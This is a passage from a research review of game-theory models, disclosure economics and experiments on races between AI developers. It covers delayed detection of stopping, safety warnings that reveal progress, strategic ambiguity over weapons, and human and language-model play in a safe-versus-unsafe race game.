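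This ceiling can still permit a lot of danger. In one example, the hazard rises as the technology advances. Progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 through a better product, and at a further 0.5 by taking market share from an equally advanced rival. Both firms would stop at a hazard of 0.3 if market shares were fixed, but competition for market share raises the ceiling to 0.8. Perfect visibility therefore limits the race but doesn't remove the extra risk that competition creates.

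Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, it cannot tell whether the rival is still developing AI. The firm that stops first loses ground during the delay, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing AI.

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, so a continuing race would last one unit on average before disaster. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at 0.25, and firms discount the future at 0.1. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth 1.2. Their formulas give the following values for the other two options, if the rival is also willing to stop:

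| Average delay | Stop first | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 |

The last column assumes that the rival has in fact stopped. Each firm would rather stop first than race forever, but it would prefer that its rival stop first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in and both lose by waiting. When news travels fast enough, the firms' expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

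In this example, an endless race can be an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least 15 units, or 15 times the average time to disaster. Slow news is a weak obstacle to stopping here because the danger is so high and each firm is sure that if it stopped, the other would stop too after finding out.

### When a rival may never stop

Firms may not be so sure. A rival might dismiss the danger, or its government might order it to continue. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by supposing that each firm is either rational or a type that never stops. They call a firm's belief that its rival is rational "perceived rationality"; an earlier draft of the paper called it trust. With an average delay of two units, their example has three regions:

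- **Below about 9 per cent trust,** neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- **Between about 9 and 17 per cent,** there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
- **Above about 17 per cent,** rational firms can still stop immediately, and the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit that falls as trust rises. At 50 per cent trust, the limit is about 4 per cent.

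These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous. Its values also break the paper's condition that the discount rate must exceed the difference between the two profit rates, although all the payoffs remain finite. With a discount rate of 0.3, a hazard of 0.6 and the same delay, the condition holds and the boundaries between the regions rise to about 64 and 90 per cent. The three regions matter more than the exact percentages.

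Faster detection has two opposite effects on these boundaries. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will respond sooner, but it also makes waiting for proof more attractive. Suppose that both firms plan to stop today. A firm that secretly continues until it receives proof avoids being the only one to stop if its rival is the type that never does. If the rival is rational, continuing adds danger and loses value until the proof arrives, and faster detection reduces both by shortening the wait.

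In the main example, if each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, three things can happen as detection improves:

- When the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, rational firms can stop together, because waiting for proof costs too much.
- When it is between about 2.3 and 0.56 units, waiting is cheap enough to undermine a joint stop, but news is still too slow for either firm to stop first. Every equilibrium ends in disaster.
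- When it is shorter than about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing is no longer an equilibrium.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an understanding that had survived under worse monitoring. Detection also cannot fully replace trust. Even if news travelled instantly, every equilibrium would be an endless race unless each firm put the chance that its rival was rational above about 5 per cent in the main example, or 27 per cent in the less dangerous one.

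Stopping may be harder to verify in practice than in the model, where news of a stop is always true and a firm that has stopped can never restart. If a developer could resume in secret, one report of a pause would reassure its rival much less, and the developer would have to keep proving that it had not resumed.

### Does it matter what rivals observe?

Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues study information about capability, whereas *Racing to Ruin* studies information about conduct. The results sort as follows:

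| What rivals learn | When it lowers the risk | When it raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| How capable each is, before a single choice | They are far apart, or luck largely decides the winner | They are close, and a small lead decides the race |
| Whether the other has stopped | News is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile | Trust is low, and better detection only makes waiting cheaper |

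This partly resolves the contradiction, because a team has a reason to hurry when it learns that a rival is close, but a reason to stop when it learns that the rival has stopped. But the models also differ in whether teams can respond to what they learn. Learning about rivals' conduct might seem more helpful than learning how close they are only because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to it.

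A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' game separates the two explanations. Suppose the teams again have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, and enmity is 0.8. If both know these capabilities and choose their safety levels at the same time, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. If the weaker team instead moves first and visibly binds itself to full safety, the leader can choose full safety too and still win, so the risk falls to zero. The leader's payoff rises from 0.25 to 1, and the weaker team's from 0.05 to 0.2.

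In this game, information about conduct can therefore remove a danger that information about capability created, but only if the weaker team commits to a safety level first and the leader sees it. If the leader committed first to any safety level above 0.25, the weaker team would do better to undercut it and win. If both committed at the same time, neither could respond, and the original risk would remain.

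Hazard information fits neither row of the table, although Ding (2026) argues in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that a laboratory that warns of a danger may also reveal its progress. Capability and conduct also overlap when rivals watch each other over time. A single test score shows how close a rival is, but a series of scores can show whether it has kept to an agreed pace. This is why hidden capabilities made pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

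## Formal models of silence and deliberate ambiguity

The models above fix in advance what rivals can see. In practice, a developer or state often chooses what to reveal, and its rivals have to guess the rest.

A classic argument in economics, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, implies that keeping quiet should rarely work. Suppose that developers can prove at no cost how safe their systems are on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A government trusts each developer according to the score it expects. If it assumed that silent developers were average, it would give them 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. The silent ones would then average 25, so every developer above 25 would publish too. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has a reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked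 reliably for AI, governments would not need disclosure laws.

### When silence survives

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure is costly. Suppose that proving a score costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points. Developers that score below 20 then stay silent, because one that scores 20 would be left with 10 after disclosing, which equals the average score of the silent developers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can still survive if no sender's cost exceeds its gain from not being taken for the worst. In the example, a developer that scores 5 would lose 10 points to gain 5, so full disclosure fails.

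Silence is also safer when the audience cannot tell whether a party has anything to disclose. If half of all developers have never run the tests, and nobody can tell which, a developer that scored below about 41 can stay silent and pass for one that has no results. Requiring every developer to run the tests would remove this option, even if publication stayed voluntary.

Old evidence causes a similar problem. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a party that hides the age of an observation that was exact when made. If the observed quantity tends to drift back towards its average, any certification cost rules out full disclosure, and parties certify fresh observations but stay silent about stale ones.

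Some facts are also hard to prove. A developer can show that its model behaved dangerously in a test, but can hardly show that no test would ever find such behaviour. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling can fail when some senders have no message that sets them apart from all the others, although full disclosure can return if senders choose what to investigate.

The audience's options also affect whether developers disclose. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines audiences with only a few possible actions, such as a regulator that can only approve or refuse a system. If the regulator approves any system with an expected score of at least 40, and the expected score is 50 when every developer stays silent, then all of them get approval and a developer that scores 90 gains nothing by proving it.

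People may not be suspicious enough of silence for unravelling to work. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders could disclose information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback about their mistakes, many receivers trusted silent senders too much.

Even with a perfectly sceptical audience, unravelling requires every party to want to appear at the same end of the scale. This is plausible for conduct information, since a developer that follows its safety framework would like others to know. It is much less plausible for capability and hazard information, because a developer may want customers to think it is ahead and rivals to think it is not.

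### A warning that also reveals progress

Ding models a laboratory whose safety warning reaches both a rival and the people who can reduce the danger. Laboratory A tests a system and finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, outside defenders can act, for example by patching vulnerable software. Laboratory B, the rival, also sees the warning and decides whether to make its next research investment sooner.

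A's warning proves only that the danger exists. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so B also learns that A may have pulled ahead. That makes catching up more valuable to B, but the danger also makes hurrying riskier, so B accelerates only if the value of catching up outweighs the added risk. If B does accelerate, A is hurt more if it is advanced, because it then has a lead to lose.

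An example needs six quantities:

- **q = 0.6** is the share of advanced laboratories among those that have found a danger.
- **u = 0.4** is how probable B must think it that A is advanced before acceleration pays.
- **K_H = 4** is what B's acceleration costs an advanced laboratory.
- **K_L = 2** is what it costs a less advanced one.
- **C = 10** is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Each laboratory's own cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and C.
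- **b** is A's benefit from warning, including any outside reward.

If B accelerates after a fraction x of warnings, A warns when its cost is below b − K_H x or b − K_L x, depending on how advanced it is. If b is 2.8 and B never accelerates, 28 per cent of advanced laboratories and 28 per cent of less advanced ones warn. Advanced laboratories then send 60 per cent of the warnings, so B would do better to accelerate. If B always accelerates, no advanced laboratory warns, because it would lose 4 to gain 2.8. Any warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and B would have no lead to catch up with.

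In equilibrium, B accelerates after half of all warnings. Of every 1,000 laboratories with a dangerous finding, 600 are advanced and 48 of those warn, as do 72 of the other 400. Advanced laboratories therefore send 40 per cent of the warnings, which is exactly the share that leaves B indifferent. Raising b to 4.2 changes everything except that share:

| | b = 2.8 | b = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 8% | 12% |
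| Other laboratories that warn | 18% | 27% |
| Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings after which B accelerates | 50% | 75% |
| Dangerous findings that lead B to accelerate | 6% | 13.5% |

Raising b to 4.2 makes the last row 2.25 times as high. A sends 50% more warnings, and each is 50% more likely to make B accelerate, so the total grows with the square of b. In general, the chance of acceleration after a warning is b / [K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)]. The denominator is 5.6 here, so B always accelerates once b reaches 5.6. If q were no higher than u, a warning would never make B accelerate.

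B cannot distinguish a laboratory that is hiding a dangerous finding from one that has none, so silence doesn't give a laboratory away, whereas under unravelling it would. Ding assumes that B would keep to its planned pace if it had no news at all, and B therefore keeps to that pace when it hears nothing. This lets advanced laboratories stay hidden among the others, as they want to.

If b is no more than K_L, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because B would assume that any laboratory that warned was ahead. Ding thinks B should instead take an unexpected warning as a sign that the sender is less advanced, because a less advanced laboratory could gain from warning under a wider range of responses from B.

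### Rewards and confidential reports

A government might try to get more warnings by paying for them. In the example, a payment that raised b from 2.8 to 4.2 would increase warnings by half but more than double acceleration. An official who watched only the warnings would think the payment had succeeded, because there would be more of them, all would be true, and the same share would come from advanced laboratories. That share stays exactly constant only because B has a single threshold for accelerating. If rivals differ in their costs, Ding finds that a larger reward raises the share somewhat, but it still produces more warnings and more acceleration per warning.

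Whether the reward is worthwhile depends on how much a warning reduces the danger. In Ding's illustration, defenders who receive a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival's acceleration adds 4. With these figures, the safest reward in the example above is b = 2.1, which makes the average chance of an accident after a dangerous finding 0.135 percentage points lower than if warnings were impossible. The reduction is 0.12 points at b = 2.8 and zero at b = 4.2. Any larger reward makes warnings harmful on balance.

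Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident in this model, because a laboratory gains from warning only if defenders make an accident less likely. It would keep quiet if it expected rival B's acceleration to cancel that gain. This result fails if the laboratory also warns to win publicity or favourable treatment from regulators. It can also fail if a warning protects the laboratory's own users while B's acceleration endangers other people.

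A confidential report to defenders avoids much of the problem. Suppose b is 4.2 for a public warning and 3.8 for a confidential one, perhaps because a confidential report reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory will give up 0.4 to avoid a loss of 4 only if the chance of that loss is at least 10 per cent. In equilibrium, B therefore accelerates after 10 per cent of public warnings instead of 75 per cent. If it did so more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and B would gain nothing by accelerating after the remaining public warnings.

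Reporting also rises in both groups, to 38 per cent of advanced laboratories (18 publicly and 20 confidentially) and 40 per cent of the others, all publicly. About 2.7 per cent of dangerous findings now lead B to accelerate, down from 13.5 per cent. If a government pays the same reward for either kind of report, the difference between their benefits stays the same, so a larger reward no longer makes B more likely to accelerate after each public warning. It still makes acceleration more common overall, because more laboratories warn publicly. Adding 1 to both benefits raises the share of dangerous findings that lead B to accelerate from 2.7 to 3.3 per cent. A confidential channel is therefore useful alongside rewards, provided that it does not leak.

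Compulsory publication would do the opposite. If every laboratory had to publish its dangerous findings, 60 per cent of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories and B would always accelerate. Defenders would hear about every danger, but with the figures above, each warning would raise the chance of an accident by a net 1 point. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator could hold compulsory test records in confidence and compare them with the public warnings to see what laboratories were withholding.

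These results depend on A's lead being small enough for B to overtake. If the lead were unbeatable, news of it would discourage B, and advanced laboratories would be the most eager to warn. The model also assumes that only one laboratory can send a warning, that the two interact only once, and that defenders always respond. It omits the test scores that real announcements often include, which reveal progress directly.

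Ding argues that laboratories do react to a rival's progress, citing OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI was reacting to news of success, not to a safety warning. Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release plans.

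### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Ding assumes that B accepts the evidence of danger. But a laboratory that is behind has a reason to exaggerate a danger if that might slow the leader, and the leader might exaggerate it to discourage pursuit. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines what happens when rivals suspect each other of exaggerating. In the model, two laboratories each have a private early-warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

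The model produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a response lags behind the change that should cause it. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for taking action. As a result, even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

Selective disclosure adds to the distrust, because a rival has less reason to believe a laboratory that shows only its most alarming evidence to make a warning sound more severe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous. A dangerous system fails any given test half the time, and a safe one fails 5 per cent of the time. If the laboratory names one test in advance and the system fails it, the rival should raise its estimate to 53 per cent. If the laboratory runs 20 independent tests and reports only a failure, the estimate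 should rise to just 15 per cent, because even a safe system would fail at least one of the 20 about 64 per cent of the time. A rival that does not know how many tests the laboratory ran may reasonably suspect that it ran many. An honest laboratory could make its warning more credible by publishing the list of tests before running them.

The model also implies that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. This is probably because the rival would soon discover any exaggeration. A rival that can reproduce a dangerous result probably has a similarly capable system, so warnings may be most believable when the race is close. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that is also when knowing each other's capabilities does the most harm. An evaluator with access to both laboratories' systems might be able to confirm a warning without the rival having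 to catch up first.

The players in Tan's model, by contrast, believe the danger is real and race anyway. A limited disaster would slow them only if it were severe enough to bring in new rules, such as liability for harm. The ICML paper gives more reason for hope in this respect, because better evidence can reduce distrust.

The more detail a laboratory gives to overcome its rival's distrust, the more it reveals about its own progress, which can worsen the problem that Ding describes. Confidential reporting protects the laboratory's lead but leaves the rival unaware of the danger. That may be acceptable for a software flaw, which defenders can patch without the rival's help, but not for a danger that only joint restraint could prevent. The ICML model focuses on persuading the rival and omits the outside defenders who make a warning worthwhile in Ding's model.

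### Leaving an arsenal uncertain

A party may also refuse to disclose because others would exploit what they learned. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers bargains in which one side, if fully informed about the other, would offer terms barely good enough to accept. The side with private information may therefore prefer to withhold it. In some equilibria, that side is even worse off than if it had no evidence it could disclose.

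Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show how a similar fear can make a state refuse weapons inspections. Their examples include Saddam Hussein, who declined to dispel doubts about weapons that Iraq no longer had. In their model, a small state may secretly try to build advanced weapons. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, after which a big power decides whether to attack. The inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so neither error nor expense explains a refusal.

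Most leaders of the small state are normal, but a few are reckless and might, for example, share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell whether a leader is reckless. The big power's leader may be a hawk, a dove or an opportunist. A hawk attacks whether or not the small state is armed, while a dove would not attack an unarmed state. An opportunist attacks an unarmed state but leaves an armed one alone if its leader seems normal.

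Suppose that no state ever admits inspectors. An unarmed state does not want to be the exception, because proof of its weakness would invite the opportunists to attack. An armed state could deter them by showing its weapons, but the big power would then suspect it of being reckless, because a reckless leader values weapons more and so has more to gain from avoiding an attack. Both kinds of state therefore refuse inspection, and unravelling fails even though proof is easy and reliable, because refusal reveals nothing about whether a state is armed. Baliga and Sjöström find another equilibrium in which every state's capability becomes known, so the model does not predict which practice will take hold.

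An example shows how each practice affects the demand for weapons. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the big power's leader is a dove, a 50 per cent chance of an opportunist and a 10 per cent chance of a hawk. If attacked, the small state loses 10 if it is unarmed and 2 if it is armed. A weapons programme costs 2 and succeeds half the time. One small-state leader in ten is reckless and always tries to arm.

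If everyone knows who is armed, an unarmed state faces a 60 per cent chance of attack and an expected loss of 6. Trying to arm cuts the expected loss to 5.1, including the cost of the programme, so every state tries. If nobody knows, the chance of attack settles at 50 per cent for both armed and unarmed states. A normal leader then expects to lose 5 with or without a programme, and is content to start one only some of the time. How often depends on the big power's payoffs. In this example, the big power loses 1 if it leaves alone an armed state with a normal leader, 6 if that leader is reckless, and 4 if it attacks an armed state. The opportunist who is only just willing to attack gains 0.35 from attacking.

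| | Capability always known | Capability never known |
|---|---|---|
| Normal leaders who try to arm | 100% | 33% |
| Small states that are armed | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of attack if unarmed | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of attack if armed | 10% | 50% |
| Normal leader's expected loss | 5.1 | 5.0 |

Ambiguity partly replaces weapons, since the possibility that a state is armed deters some opportunists. In this example, both sides prefer ambiguity to disclosure. A dove in the big power expects to lose 0.45 under ambiguity and 0.75 under disclosure, because fewer states are armed under ambiguity. But the overall chance of an attack rises from 35 to 50 per cent under ambiguity, because opportunists sometimes attack armed states by mistake. Baliga and Sjöström show that such mistakes can make ambiguity good for the big power and bad for the small one.

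Ambiguity can benefit every type of big-power leader only when weapons are neither too expensive nor too cheap. If they are expensive enough, a normal leader would not arm even under full disclosure, so the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are cheap, most states arm with or without ambiguity, and opportunists would rather know which ones have succeeded.

When the big power's types disagree, its demands can also affect whether the small state arms. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which opportunists demand inspections, while hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message because they want the small state to stay unarmed. If the small state hears the demand, it always tries to arm, and admits inspectors if it succeeds. If it hears the conciliatory message, it is less likely to arm and refuses inspection. This equilibrium breaks down if hawks are too common relative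 to doves, because the small state can no longer trust a conciliatory message.

An unarmed state has reason to refuse inspection because the big power cannot commit to leaving it alone once inspectors confirm that it is unarmed. Better protection of secrets would not help, because the finding that it has no weapons is enough to expose it to attack. The state would need some guarantee against attack before it could safely accept inspection, so its refusal is poor evidence that it is cheating.

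Baliga and Sjöström's model leaves out several features that would matter for AI. It treats a weapons programme as a single step, but they note that real programmes take several steps and that a state partway through may be especially vulnerable to attack. The model also includes only one big power. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* adds a second adversary, so that one is inclined to attack the state if it is weak and the other to attack before it becomes strong. Whether ambiguity can last then depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. A state developing powerful AI could face both threats if some rivals would exploit its falling behind and others would attack to prevent it from gaining a decisive lead, as *The Manhattan Trap* warns.

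The model also leaves out prestige and other benefits that a state gets only from publicly known weapons. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that states would abandon ambiguity if those benefits were large enough. AI companies need to show customers and investors what their products can do, so the argument fits a secret state programme better than a company selling its best models. It could still apply to a company's unreleased systems, since proof that the company had nothing better in reserve might encourage a rival to press its advantage.

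## Behavioural experiments and simulation games

Researchers use formal models to work out what self-interested rivals should do. They use role-playing games and experiments with paid volunteers to see how people act when they face similar choices, although each game or experiment leaves out something important about real AI development.

### People in a two-player race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* online in 2024 and 2025. They paired participants as the heads of rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.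 The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split them. Players also earned a point or two each round, with more for choosing Unsafe.

Unsafe choices carried a risk, but only for a player who won or tied. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of losing all their points, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half of it. The researchers set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For players who make the same choice throughout, their formulas give these average scores:

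| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better plan whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best to copy the other's plan, as in an assurance game. But players could switch between rounds, which made a rival who always chose Safe easy to exploit. A single Unsafe move against such a rival would win the race by half a step and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that move would carry a risk of about 7 per cent and raise the player's average score from 59 to about 103.

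Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at either level of risk, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how often they did so.

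The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that players were not behaving as the model predicted. Players in this version chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The lower risk may explain this, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent version, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent version. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

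### What a rival's move predicted

After the data refuted their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's previous choice. If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time.

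The size of this effect is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had also registered a different statistical model, which gives each pair of players its own underlying tendency to choose Unsafe. In that model, a rival's Unsafe move raises the odds by only about a third, and the result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. The researchers warn against reading the figures as the causal effect of one move on the next.

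The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis excludes each player's first move (p = 0.113). The pattern also does not hold among players who had just chosen Unsafe, since those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Cautious players who fall behind may well feel pressure to catch up, but the data do not show that players who are behind are more reckless in general.

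Two features of the design limit how far the experiment's results apply to AI companies. One is that the risk was private. A reckless winner could lose everything, but the rival lost nothing, so players' only reason to care about each other's conduct was competitive. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player could even do better by finishing half a step behind, because only the winner faced the risk. In most of the formal models above, a disaster hurts everyone, including whoever comes second. The experiment did not test whether people would race less if a rival's carelessness could ruin them too.

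Both players also saw each other's choice, score, progress and accumulated risk after every round. They could therefore detect an Unsafe move within one round, without having to trust anyone's word. Since no group played with hidden moves, the study cannot show how secrecy affects behaviour. If people do copy what they see, seeing a Safe move might calm a rival just as seeing an Unsafe one provokes it. With hidden moves, players might have raced more because they suspected the worst, or less because they had nothing to retaliate against. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding transparency, monitoring and commitments in later experiments.

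### Language models playing the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play this race, with Fernández Domingos and Han among the co-authors. Each model played against copies of itself. The researchers compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. They also trained a statistical model on each group's choices to see which facts about the race best predicted the next move. Results for the human players and five of the models were:

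| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Predictive weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

A model can match the human average while playing quite differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move hardly helped to predict its choices. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more cautious than people, but its choices tracked its rival's about as closely as people's choices tracked their rivals'.

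People also varied far more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted all the players' early moves into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, whereas 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. That is close to what the researchers' evolutionary model predicts at its main setting, where Unsafe play falls from 99 per cent to 2 per cent. People barely changed their behaviour between the same two risk levels.

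A one-sentence instruction could outweigh all of this. When the researchers told the models that their company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very averse to them, Unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to take risks made no detectable difference, though this was a trait measured before the game rather than an order given during it. Still, anyone using language models to simulate a race between AI companies could get almost any result by changing how the prompt describes the companies' leaders.

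It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. The seven may do better. Each model also played against copies of itself, so a cautious model always met a cautious rival.

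The researchers tested two of the models in larger races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. These results cannot settle the theorists' disagreement about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, partly because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round.

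### A shared danger with a known or unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a game in which disaster strikes everyone unless the group does enough to prevent it. The race experiment, by contrast, had a prize to win but no common danger. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into 40 groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change, so the results bear on other shared dangers too.

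Each student received €11 to spend or keep, on top of a €20 fee. They could contribute up to 10 cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to 10 expensive ones at €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten members. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but none were binding. The students then chose their real contributions at the same time and learned what the others had done only when it was too late to respond.

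With a threshold of 150 chips, this is an assurance game. If the other nine members contribute 15 chips each, the tenth ends up with €12.50 by doing the same. By contributing nothing, the tenth would save €6 on chips but trigger the disaster and end up with €2.75. But if nobody else contributes, trying to reach the threshold alone is pointless.

In some groups, a computerized spinning wheel chose the threshold after the students had contributed, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. In that range, each extra chip cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. With the usual €0.05 added, an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the whole group, but costs the buyer €1. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the group would do best to contribute all 200 chips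 but each member would rather leave the expensive ones to others.

In a further variation, the wheel chose the size of the loss, between €10 and €20. Ten groups played each version:

| | Threshold and loss known | Loss uncertain | Threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average target proposed | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average total pledged | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Average total contributed | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
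| Groups that avoided disaster | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster. In each of the other two, one student caused the failure by contributing far less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, 16 of 20 groups contributed so little that disaster was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and the wheel landed on disaster for all four.

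The students facing an unknown threshold understood the danger. They proposed higher targets and pledged more than the other groups, but contributed about half of what they had pledged. Between 75 and 82 per cent of them gave less than their pledge, whereas 98 per cent of the students who knew the threshold gave at least as much as theirs. Questionnaire answers suggest that many of the students facing an unknown threshold used their proposals to encourage others to give.

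### What makes a promise believable

These results qualify the earlier point that an announcement of restraint proves little even in an assurance game. The students could not check anyone's contribution before making their own, yet almost everyone kept their word when the threshold was known. Barrett and Dannenberg's explanation is that each student could see the others had a strong incentive to be trustworthy. Someone who pledged 15 chips and believed the rest of the group would deliver had good reason to do the same. Their review of earlier experiments also found that exchanging messages greatly helps people coordinate on the better outcome in games of this kind, even when a sender might gain by misleading the others. Messages help much less reliably in prisoner's dilemmas.

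For AI, this suggests that the most useful hazard information would show where the danger begins. Uncertainty about where the threshold lay ruined cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, because even a loss of €10 made contributing worthwhile. If developers are warned only that advanced AI could be catastrophic, they still don't know how far they can safely go, and each can hope that its own next step is harmless. Evidence that a specific capability is dangerous without a specific safeguard would give them something closer to a known threshold, like the 150 chips in the experiment.

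Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would survive a little uncertainty about the threshold but collapse once the uncertainty passed a dividing line. Their laboratory results strongly supported this. In the 2012 game, the last expensive chip is worth buying for a selfish student only if it cuts the chance of disaster by at least 6.3 percentage points. That requires the possible thresholds to span no more than about 16 chips, but in the experiment they spanned 100. A larger loss or cheaper precautions would raise the 16-chip limit.

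A later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, though often not enough to avoid disaster.

Cooperation was easier in the experiment than it would be in an AI race. The students were equals, and none could win a prize by getting ahead of the others. They all believed what the experimenters told them about the disaster, whereas AI developers disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely. Partial steps towards safety also had no strategic value, since no student could overtake another who held back. A precise and accepted threshold might therefore be necessary but not sufficient for an unverified agreement on AI.

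Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that science can remove enough uncertainty about the climate, and recommend changing the payoffs instead. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If losing that trade costs a country more than it gains by free riding, it has reason to join as long as it expects others to join, wherever the threshold lies.

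### Role-playing the race

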